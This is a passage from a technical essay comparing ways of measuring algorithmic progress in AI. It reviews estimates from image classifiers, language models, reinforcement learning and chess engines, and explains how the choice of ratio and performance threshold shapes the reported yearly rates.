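Further evidence comes from Patel and Han, who combined model designs and training texts from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer text alone gave a 12-fold gain and newer model designs alone gave 3.7-fold, which would make 44-fold if the gains multiplied. Changing both together gave about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the new designs added only about 25 percent to the gain from newer text.

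They nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. The two findings are compatible, because effects that add up in benchmark points become compute factors that multiply only if each tenfold increase in compute raises every model's score by the same amount. The joint gain is also a value of S, measured at the lower compute where the improved model matches the old one. Model changes that help mainly at larger scales would contribute less there.

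Overlap is a problem for totals that combine results from separate papers, but not for a chain in which each factor compares the complete methods of one year with those of the next. Gundlach and colleagues found a related bias in the combined totals, because papers that introduce a method usually report a larger gain than later papers that compare it with others.

### Gains that stop applying

A more basic objection to compounding is that many improvements matter for only a few years. A technique contributes to a later frontier model only if developers still use it at that scale and it helps with abilities people still care about. Better selection of training text may stop helping when models become large enough to need all the available text. Training data aimed at a particular benchmark stops being useful when developers move on to harder tests. If each year's gain applies mainly to that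 year's models, multiplying the yearly gains together has little meaning.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that methods improve tenfold in each of three years, but each gain applies only between the performance of the previous year's best model and that of the current year's. The chained product is 1,000 whether we use R or S for the yearly factors. Over the whole period, however, only the first gain helps to match the oldest model and only the last helps to match the newest, so S and R are both 10. The product is far larger than either ratio here, whereas it lay between them in the earlier example.

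However, the most important improvements rarely stop helping at larger scales. Transformers still beat LSTMs, the Chinchilla rule still beats the Kaplan rule, and reinforcement learning for reasoning probably remains useful too. In the first two cases, the gain appears to grow with compute, so reusing the factor measured when developers made the change would understate R.

The evidence supports the reply for those two changes, although the large-scale gains come from extrapolation and a fitted formula. It supports the objection for data filtering, where Mohri and colleagues measured gains that reversed, though only on small samples of text. Post-training gains have no comparable measurement across scales. A forecaster who compounds a single yearly rate assumes, without anyone having shown it, that persistent, growing and expiring gains balance out.

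## What published estimates of algorithmic progress measure

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to more than fiftyfold a year. None of the main estimates measures R. Some measure S by finding later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and others fit a statistical model in which R and S are equal by assumption. The difference between R and S therefore explains little of the spread in yearly rates, though it matters a great deal when analysts compound a rate over a decade.

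Hernandez and Brown retrained the networks they compared, but nearly all later estimates are observational. Analysts record the training compute, release date and performance of released models, then attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to the way economists measure productivity as the part of growth that capital and labour don't explain. Any error in the assumed scaling curve also ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

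### Image classifiers and the choice of threshold

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving in the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy is a value of S. From 2012 to 2019, that compute halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. Retraining the networks makes this an unusually clean measurement, but it applies only to that level of accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, relied on published results instead. They extended an existing dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They assumed that accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and that developers' efficiency in using each grows at a constant yearly rate. They found no clear evidence of progress in using data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, equivalent to a 2.5-fold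 saving a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time. Their statistical model allows only one rate of compute saving for all levels of accuracy, so it can't distinguish R from S.

They also tested how much the choice of accuracy threshold matters when an analyst simply tracks the compute needed to reach it. The yearly savings in the last column are converted from their halving times:

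| Accuracy threshold | Months for required compute to halve | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70 percent | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80 percent | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84 percent | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88 percent | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu explain that an easy threshold makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. At a hard threshold, early models might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement appears to come from algorithms. R and S differ for the same reason, because S uses the old model's performance as the threshold and R uses the new model's.

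However, the table is only indirect evidence of a widening gap. An analyst can't track a threshold until a model has reached it, so every row is still a rate for S, with a different old model and a different period. The last row probably depends on very few models, since leading models trained without extra data had reached only about 87 percent, and its yearly saving of 250,000-fold isn't credible as a lasting trend. Without that row, the halving time falls by about 30 percent as the threshold rises. That effect is much weaker, but it is in the direction a widening gap would produce.

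Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress partly because they used a low accuracy threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu's own table gives little support for this. The threshold was AlexNet's accuracy, about 63 percent, and the table shows halving times of under eight months at thresholds of 60 and 70 percent, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that retrained models benefit from newer software libraries, which would hide some progress, but faster software shouldn't change a count of FLOP much. Most of the difference probably comes from which models each paper included and how it obtained the compute figures.

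### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The widely quoted rate of threefold a year comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They collected results for more than 400 language models and could use 231 of them. Other researchers had tested most of these models on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Ho and colleagues then fitted the Chinchilla loss formula with two extra factors, q_N and q_D, for how efficiently developers use parameters and data. In simplified form, with no irreducible loss:

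L = P / (q_N × N)^α + Q / (q_D × D)^β

Each factor grows by a constant percentage every year. All developers in a given year have the same efficiency, and the exponents never change.

These assumptions make R and S equal. A developer with compute C can choose any N and D for which 6 × N × D = C. The product of effective parameters and effective data is then q_N × q_D × C / 6, so the lowest loss the developer can reach depends only on q_N × q_D × C. Switching to the methods of a later year has the same effect as multiplying C by a fixed number, whether C is large or small, so the curves for any two years are parallel, and R and S both equal that number.

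The fitted rate is a halving of required compute every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or 2.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues describe this rate in terms of S, as a fall in the compute needed for a set level of performance. They describe their best-known total in terms of R, writing that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. Switching between the two descriptions is valid only because the model makes the curves parallel.

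The total is much less certain than the yearly rate. A halving time of 8.4 months compounds to about 7,400-fold over nine years and about 20,000-fold over ten. The confidence interval for the halving time puts the nine-year total anywhere from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation and note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between models in their data. They add that their work is not compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a much larger one, which is a reason not to read the total as S.

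### Tests for gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues knew that some gains might depend on scale. In an appendix, they calculate that the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model. These are values of S, because the calculation starts from the loss that a developer following the Kaplan rule would reach. Their main model cannot represent a gain that changes with scale.

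The same limitation affects their estimate for the Transformer. They assumed that switching to Transformers lowers the loss by a fixed percentage and leaves the exponents unchanged, and they found a compute-equivalent gain of 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP. The fits of Gundlach and colleagues imply an S of about 340 at 10^22 FLOP. The two results come from different data, and the interval around 6.6 runs from 3.2 to 28, but much of the disagreement follows from the assumptions, because a model that gives both curves the same exponent represents a steeper curve as a modest average shift.

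Ho and colleagues did test models with changing exponents, by checking how well each could predict language models left out of the fit:

| What may change | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Efficiency only (their main model) | 0.0486 |
| Efficiency, and the exponents gradually over time | 0.0486 |
| Efficiency, with separate exponents for Transformers | 0.0501 |
| Exponents only | 0.0630 |
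| Nothing | 0.0631 |

Ho and colleagues concluded that progress through changing exponents had been negligible, partly because most of the progress in the second model came from efficiency. The test is clear evidence against the idea that all progress came from steeper curves. It doesn't show whether some of it did, since the first two models predict equally well and the third is only slightly worse. The data are also poorly suited to measuring slopes. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and they think it is hard to distinguish Kaplan's exponents from Chinchilla's within that range.

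*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that Gundlach and colleagues showed "conclusively" that a single efficiency factor is the wrong model. That is too strong, because the LSTM curve in their experiment covers only a tenfold range of compute. But the observational data don't support the single factor any better than the alternatives.

In another appendix, Ho and colleagues measure S without fitting a model, by looking for later systems that matched an earlier one. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM's performance halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2's and 6.9 months for Gopher's. Gopher's loss is by far the lowest of the three, yet its halving time isn't the shortest, so these cases don't show the pattern that Erdil and Besiroglu found. But there are too few models at each level to rule it out.

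Both papers also estimate what share of past improvement came from algorithms. The share depends on the order in which we imagine the changes, because we measure the benefit of the new algorithms at the old amount of compute if developers adopt them first, and at the new amount if developers add compute first. This resembles the choice between S and R, except that here we compare performance at equal compute. Both papers average over the possible orders using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The average share for algorithms is between 25 and 70 percent for most image classifiers, and between 5 and 40 percent for language models. These averages don't show how much the share varies with the order.

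### Selection bias

Another problem affects the shared estimate of R and S, not the difference between them. The 2024 model treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that their skill varies and that they probably decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments.

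If developers with better methods also tend to use more data, their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the analyst can see only how much data they used. The fit then exaggerates how much data helps and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use less data, the fit makes data look less useful than it is and overestimates progress. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. A company with skilled data engineers may have the best methods and the largest dataset, while a company that only wants to stay ahead may stop scaling once it leads.

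He simulated data with a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, to see how large the bias could be. The standard method produced estimates of 16.5 percent when the correlation between skill and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed skill to vary.

There is some evidence that the actual bias is upward. In the fitted formula, progress in using data equals the yearly decline in the data term divided by the exponent β. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, but experiments with fixed algorithms, which can't suffer from this bias, give about 0.37. If we use the experimental value and leave the yearly decline as it is, the growth rate falls to about a ninth. Because this rate is exponential, growth that would have compounded to 22,000-fold compounds to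 only about threefold.

Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, and there is good reason to think it is too large. The experimental exponent describes reducible loss, while Ho and colleagues fitted total loss. Total loss falls by a smaller percentage than reducible loss when developers add data, which lowers β, and also when methods improve. Both parts of the fraction therefore shrink, and their ratio may hardly change. When Ho and colleagues added an irreducible loss to the model, the halving time was 8.8 months instead of 8.4, but this is a weak check because the fitted irreducible loss was close to zero. They attribute their small exponents to the range of models in their data. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho nevertheless called the objection potentially devastating for his estimate.

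The same bias could affect Erdil and Besiroglu's fit in either direction. It doesn't affect Hernandez and Brown's measurement, because they didn't have to infer the value of compute from developers' choices.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of what recent models can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They could estimate both on a single scale because different benchmarks had been used to test some of the same models. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

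They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing Meta's Llama models of different sizes within each of three generations. Each generation used one training recipe, so differences in skill between developers can't distort the estimate, which avoids that part of Whitfill's problem. The average k was 0.168. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so fitting all the models together would probably have made k too high and the estimate of progress too low.

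Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The range around this estimate is 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give twentyfold. If we follow the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate is ninefold.

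R and S are again equal by assumption, because with the same k for all methods, the gap between two recipes is e^((b_new − b_old)/k) at every level of capability. The paper acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong, since required compute might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but there wasn't enough data to test this. The slopes do differ across the three Llama generations. Llama 3.1 has the flattest, at 0.12, so its advantage over Llama 2 would shrink with scale and R would be smaller than S. However, the researchers distrust that value, and four models per generation are too few to establish a trend.

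### Following the cheapest model at each level

A simpler method, which needs no scaling curve, is to pick a level of capability, find the least compute anyone has used to reach it at each date, and draw a line through those points. The slope is a direct estimate of S per year. Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix to the 2025 paper and got rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but they thought the method too unreliable for their main result.

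An analysis from December 2025 defended it and reached a higher figure. The analysis combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the required compute fell 16-fold a year at the median level of capability. An average weighted by judgement, with more weight on levels that had more data, gave 57-fold a year, usually rounded to 60.

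The individual lines are very noisy. The required compute fell about twofold a year at a score of 50 and 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45, and neighbouring scores shouldn't differ by that much. The rates also don't rise steadily with the score. The annual fall was 70-fold at a score of 10, ninefold at 20, 26-fold at 35 and sixfold at 60. The method therefore gives no clear sign that the gap widens with performance.

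Part of the noise comes from old models that used more compute than the methods of their time required. S counts this excess as later progress. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to rough estimates. Methods had not improved by that much in a week. GPT-4 causes a similar distortion at the lowest levels. It scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the lines for those levels start with a model that was much better than necessary.

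A critic of the analysis argued that this problem accounted for the whole result. Developers of models such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 are widely thought to have made up for weaker methods with extra compute. The critic said analysts should report separate rates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When the analyst reran the calculation without the suspect models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the problem did not account for the whole result, but still considered the change large for the removal of so few models.

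The rerun shows that a couple of wasteful models don't explain the result, but the estimate is still imprecise, and the critic gave other reasons to think it is too high. Developers of newer models may have tuned them more closely to the benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, and the index used their scores at the highest setting. They need less training compute to reach the same score partly because they use more compute for each answer. The analyst considered this extra cost minor, since even difficult tasks are usually cheap to run, but the critic thought it mattered for the tasks people now pay for.

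Many leading models have no reliable compute estimate, so the analysis can miss efficient ones, which can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. Missing an efficient early model makes the rate too fast, because the line starts too high. For example, OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. The rate is too slow if the missing model is a recent one.

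By the end, the analyst and the critic disagreed more about the method than about the rate. Both accepted that threefold a year is too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. The analyst's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Both also forecast progress from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The analyst expected some model to reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026. The critic expected about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

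Current scores alone aren't enough to grade the forecasts. The analyst expected Artificial Analysis to change its mix of benchmarks over time, and a score of 65 on a different mix may not represent the same capability. Fair grading would require scoring the past year's small models on the 2025 version and estimating how much compute each one used.

### A best guess of tenfold

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho collects estimates for pre-training that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, which covers all training compute, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He defines progress as a fall in the compute needed for the same capability, so this is a guess about S. He stresses that the evidence is poor and his number could easily change.

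One of Ho's supporting examples is closer to R, because it estimates how much more compute the older approach would have needed to match a new model. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but scored far higher on MMLU. Ho converts the higher score into compute using the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models that don't reason before answering. He estimates progress of two- to fivefold a year, or roughly 30- to 3,000-fold over five years.

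The example doesn't measure R cleanly, because the later OpenAI models had better methods than those of 2020 as well as more compute. The relation therefore makes extra compute look more effective than it was. With GPT-3's methods alone, OpenAI would probably have needed more compute than the example implies. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b reasons before answering, and part of its lead comes from the compute it spends on each answer.

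### Where the spread comes from

The yearly factors below are converted from halving times where necessary:

| Study | Period | Quantity measured | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | S at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | R and S assumed equal, image classifiers | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, main model | 2012–2023 | R and S assumed equal, pre-training | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
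| Ho and colleagues, 2024, appendix | 2019–2023 | S at three levels of loss | 1.7- to 4.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main model | up to 2025 | R and S assumed equal, benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, appendix | up to 2025 | S at several levels of capability | 10-fold (2 to 400) |
| Lines fitted to the Artificial Analysis index | 2023–2025 | S at 12 levels of capability | 16- to 57-fold |
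| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | recent years | S, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The choice of performance level contributes more to this spread than the confusion of R with S, which can't be the main cause because the highest and lowest results are both values of S. Within a single dataset, changing the level changes the rate from 1.7-fold to 4.1-fold in one case and from twofold to 400-fold in another. Some of that variation might reflect a real change in the gap between the curves, but most of it is probably noise, because the rates at neighbouring levels are so erratic.

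The estimates differ most clearly between older and newer data. Those based on images or on text prediction up to 2023 are mostly between 1.7-fold and fourfold a year, while those based on recent benchmarks are between sixfold and 57-fold. The two groups differ in both period and post-training, so we can't separate the effects. Methods may have improved faster after 2023, or pre-training may have improved at its old pace while post-training raised benchmark scores. The December 2025 analysis mostly leaves post-training out of its compute estimates, so it counts the gains from post-training as progress without counting most of the compute used. Ho would like a separate trend for post-training, but developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

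The choice of definition matters more for totals over many years than for yearly rates. In the earlier example of a single switch from LSTMs to Transformers, R grew about 1.73-fold a year while S stayed the same. A yearly factor of that size would be hard to detect among the estimates in the table, but over ten years it compounds to a factor of about 240.

The disagreement over the total since 2012 is largely of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the 7.9-fold gain from their small experiments by published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better tokenisers, and get about 76-fold. That is a value of S for a small old model, and it is nearly 300 times lower than the 22,000 in the 2024 paper. Their reconstruction for the largest training runs of 2023 gives 3,360-fold without better data. The threefold gain they cite for data raises this to about 10,000, roughly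 half the 2024 paper's figure. The interval around that figure runs from 190 to 17 million, so the agreement could easily be luck.

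## Other experimental evidence: retrained models, speech recognition and chess engines

Estimates that assume parallel scaling curves can't show whether R and S differ, but experiments can if researchers run both the old and the new method at several amounts of compute. Experiments on speech models, small language models and reinforcement learning give mixed results, and most of them measure only one of the two ratios. Researchers have tried to measure both for chess engines, which take few resources to run at any speed.

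### LSTMs and Transformers on speech

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) compared LSTMs with Transformers on 23,000 hours of English voice commands. The models took in each recording as 100 short slices a second and learned to predict the slices that followed. Droppo and Elibol trained several sizes of each design for 300,000 updates, which was less than one pass over the recordings. For each design, they fitted a power law to the lowest loss that any model reached with a given amount of compute.

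After they subtracted an irreducible loss of 0.306, the exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a Transformer. The ratio of the exponents is about 1.18, so a tenfold saving corresponds to an R of about 15. Gundlach and colleagues' fits for text give an R of about 24 for the same saving.

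This result partly answers the objection that the LSTMs in the text experiment had only one layer at every size. Droppo and Elibol made both designs deeper as they made them wider, in the proportions that had worked best for each in early tests. The Transformer curve was still steeper. A single value for the irreducible loss also fitted both designs.

However, the paper describes a single learning-rate schedule for all the models. If that schedule suited small LSTMs better than large ones, tuning could explain part of the difference in slope. The paper also gives no uncertainty for the exponents. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, where the gain from switching to Transformers is below one and R is smaller than S. Droppo and Elibol expected Transformers to become more efficient as models grew, if the trends continued. Their experiment is evidence that the slopes differ, but it doesn't show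 a large R.

### Why an earlier study found equal slopes

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, concluded that better designs lower the curve of error against dataset size without changing its slope. They used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained models on increasingly large portions of a dataset and searched for the best model size at each step.

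Hestness and colleagues trained their language models on between 0.1 and 40 percent of the Billion Word dataset. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks (another design with a running memory) all had an exponent of about 0.066, to within 1 percent. Two quite different speech recognition systems had nearly the same exponent as each other, about 0.30. The researchers wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

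The findings most likely disagree because Hestness and colleagues compared different networks. All their language models were recurrent, carrying a memory forward as LSTMs do. The Transformer appeared only that year, and they didn't test it. Recurrent networks could have equal slopes while a design that works differently has a steeper one.

Their exponents also describe how loss falls with the amount of training text, not with compute. The best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the amount of text for two-layer LSTMs and the 0.78 power for four-layer ones. With a fixed number of passes over the text, compute therefore grows as the 1.69 or 1.78 power. The compute exponents are then about 0.039 and 0.037, and their ratio is 1.05. At that ratio, a tenfold saving would correspond to an R of about 11. Switching from text to compute thus produces only a small difference in slope, too small to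 explain the ratios of 1.18 and 1.39 for Transformers.

The axis can still change which method looks better. For models that predict one character at a time, the optimiser Adam gave about 5 percent lower loss than stochastic gradient descent from the same amount of text, but its best models had 8 to 11 times as many parameters. By the same conversion, stochastic gradient descent could have closed a 5 percent difference with less than three times the compute, so Adam was probably the worse choice in that experiment when measured by compute.

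These studies suggest that most refinements within a family of networks shift the curve without changing its slope, while switching to a different family can make it steeper. The claim about switching families depends mainly on two comparisons of LSTMs with Transformers.

### Gains at two sizes of language model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scales. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold.

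They calculated this range from translation results that the Transformer's inventors published in 2017. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an older system trained with 7.7 × 10^19, which is 23 times as much compute. A larger Transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, did about as well as an older system trained with 1.2 × 10^21, or 52 times as much. Each factor is an estimate of both S for the older system and R for the Transformer.

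The rise from 23 to 52 is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the two comparisons differ in more than scale. The 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP went into an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the developers combined, and the old methods might have reached that quality with less compute. The range also overlaps the wide confidence interval around the roughly sevenfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

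Sanderson and colleagues then ran their own experiment with small versions of GPT-2. They added techniques to a baseline model at two sizes and trained every version for 50,000 steps on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training text:

| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers in range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
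| Rotary embeddings (represent the order of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares part of the attention calculation) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper classes every technique in the top three rows as compute-independent, yet their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline is real, R is smaller than S for these techniques. Two model sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support calling the gains independent of compute.

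The table also mixes the two ratios. When a technique helped, Sanderson and colleagues divided the baseline's 50,000 steps by the number of steps the modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss, which gives S. When the modified model never reached that loss, they counted the steps the baseline needed to reach the modified model's best loss, which gives R. The values of 0.67 and 0.52 are therefore R, and those above one are S.

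Two of the published gains don't agree with the published losses. At 110 million parameters, the baseline's lowest loss was 3.542, while multi-query attention reached 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418. Both techniques beat the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be above one, not 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are correct, sparse attention changed from harmful to helpful between the two sizes, which would be a stronger case of scale dependence than the paper claims.

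### Reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare recipes for reinforcement learning. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training and fitted an S-shaped curve:

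pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. They measured compute in GPU-hours, so a recipe that wastes less of the chips' time also counts as more efficient.

Some changes raised the ceiling on the pass rate. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision, for example, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and repeated runs of one recipe suggested an error of only about 0.02. According to these fits, no amount of reinforcement learning would bring the low-precision recipe to a pass rate of 0.58. R is therefore infinite for a new model with that pass rate, although S is finite for any old model.

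That ceiling applies to one combination of methods. Khatri and colleagues' final recipe included several other improvements, and removing the higher precision from it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer without the precision fix could therefore have got past 0.52 by changing something else. The fitted ceiling also depends partly on the formula, which assumes that a ceiling exists.

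Other changes mainly affected steepness. In the final recipe, replacing an older loss function with a newer one raised B from 1.77 to 2.01 and left the ceiling about the same. When two curves have the same start and ceiling, R and S are related as they are for power laws, so here R = S^1.14. If the new loss function halved the compute needed, R would be only about 2.2.

The experiments also include methods that help only above a certain amount of compute. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final pass rate. Larger batches, which use more problems for each update, had the same effect. For an old model with little reinforcement learning, S would be below one if developers had to use the longer answers. For a new model near its ceiling, R could be infinite.

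Khatri and colleagues tested their extrapolations more directly than most scaling studies do. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. This supports extrapolating a stable recipe to twice the compute, but estimates of R for LSTMs often extrapolate by factors of thousands or more.

### Retraining old recipes beside new ones

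Researchers who propose a new architecture often retrain older designs for comparison. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced a language model without attention, compares that model with two generations of Transformer. The older one uses the architecture of GPT-3, from 2020. The newer one follows PaLM and LLaMA, with rotary embeddings, changes to the network's units and normalisation, and higher learning rates.

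Models of several sizes were trained with both recipes on the same collection of text, so R and S can be calculated from their curves wherever the losses overlap. The comparison leaves out progress in data, and some of the gap may come from tuning, because GPT-3's architecture might also have benefited from higher learning rates. The paper reports that Mamba matched the stronger Transformer recipe. Like the results for xLSTM, this suggests that networks without attention don't all have the plain LSTM's shallow curve.

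Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes closer to comparing everything developers knew at two dates. They combined seven model recipes with seven bodies of text from 2019 to 2025, at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They chose the best model size for each budget and adjusted the learning rates. All their gains are values of S, because each starts from the older recipe's score.

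Their joint gain of about 15-fold at 10^19 FLOP means that the 2025 methods needed about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the 2019 methods, well inside the tested range. To measure R for the best 2025 model, the researchers would have had to train the 2019 recipe with at least 15 times their largest budget, or about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP if the curves are parallel and more if the gap widens.

Patel and Han suspect that the curves aren't parallel. They suggest that for large models, better text may matter less and improvements in model design may matter more. If so, R would be below S for data and above S for model design. They propose repeating the experiment at larger scales to test this.

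The choice of test also affected their results. The NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe on benchmark questions at 10^19 FLOP, but better at predicting held-out text. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose.

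### Both comparisons in chess

Chess engines are programs that search through possible moves and evaluate the resulting positions. An engine usually plays better with more time, so experimenters can vary its compute without training anything. When applied to engines, R and S refer to compute used during play.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked on a forum, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He proposed two matches between an old and a new engine, each among the best of its time. In the first match, which measures S, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, which measures R, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs. He imagined that the new engine might need only 1 percent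 of the old hardware's compute, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware's.

Christiano interpreted S as the improvement at the level of play the old engine was built for. R also includes the benefit of adapting software to bigger computers. He noted that S understates progress if developers have stopped trying to make engines play well on slow machines. He offered $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment.

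A forum user called hippke had already measured something close to S. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, from 2020, hippke limited how many positions the engine Stockfish 8 could examine. With the computing power of a 1994 desktop computer, Stockfish reached the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. Compared with the leading engines of earlier years, Stockfish saved at most two to three orders of magnitude of compute. It saved less on the slowest machines, as we would expect if the savings grow with performance.

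One commentator used hippke's graphs to estimate both ratios for Fritz, the engine that won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute, so S is about 50. But more compute could hardly bring the old engines to the 2015 level, so R is too large to state. This estimate is informal, but it comes closest to measuring both ratios for one old and one new program.

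To measure R directly, hippke gave old engines more time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (July 2021) reports that Stockfish 3 (2013) needed 32 times the compute, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35, to match Stockfish 13 (2021). The results were consistent across the time limits hippke tried, so R and S are probably similar within that range of limits, but the range was narrow and all the games were very fast.

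The older engine Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish. The match gave no ratio, because an engine that loses every game could be slightly or enormously too weak. Using published ratings, hippke calculated that the first draw might take about 2,200 games.

The gap widens in chess partly because extra compute brings diminishing returns. In the discussion of Christiano's question, one commenter estimated that doubling an engine's compute adds about 300 rating points on very slow machines, 70 in the usual range and 30 at high levels of compute. Suppose a new engine leads an old one by 210 points when both have the same compute. In the usual range, the old engine can catch up with three doublings, or 8 times the compute. Where each doubling adds only 30 points, closing the same lead takes seven doublings, or 128 times the compute, a multiple 16 times as large as in the usual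 range.

The result also depends on which modern engine we choose. Leela, which uses a neural network, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach the same level on slow hardware. Christiano would allow whichever modern engine works best on that hardware. He also wanted to exclude tables of solved endgames if making them took more compute than the old developers could have obtained, because the compute used during play doesn't include it.

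### An experiment that would measure both ratios

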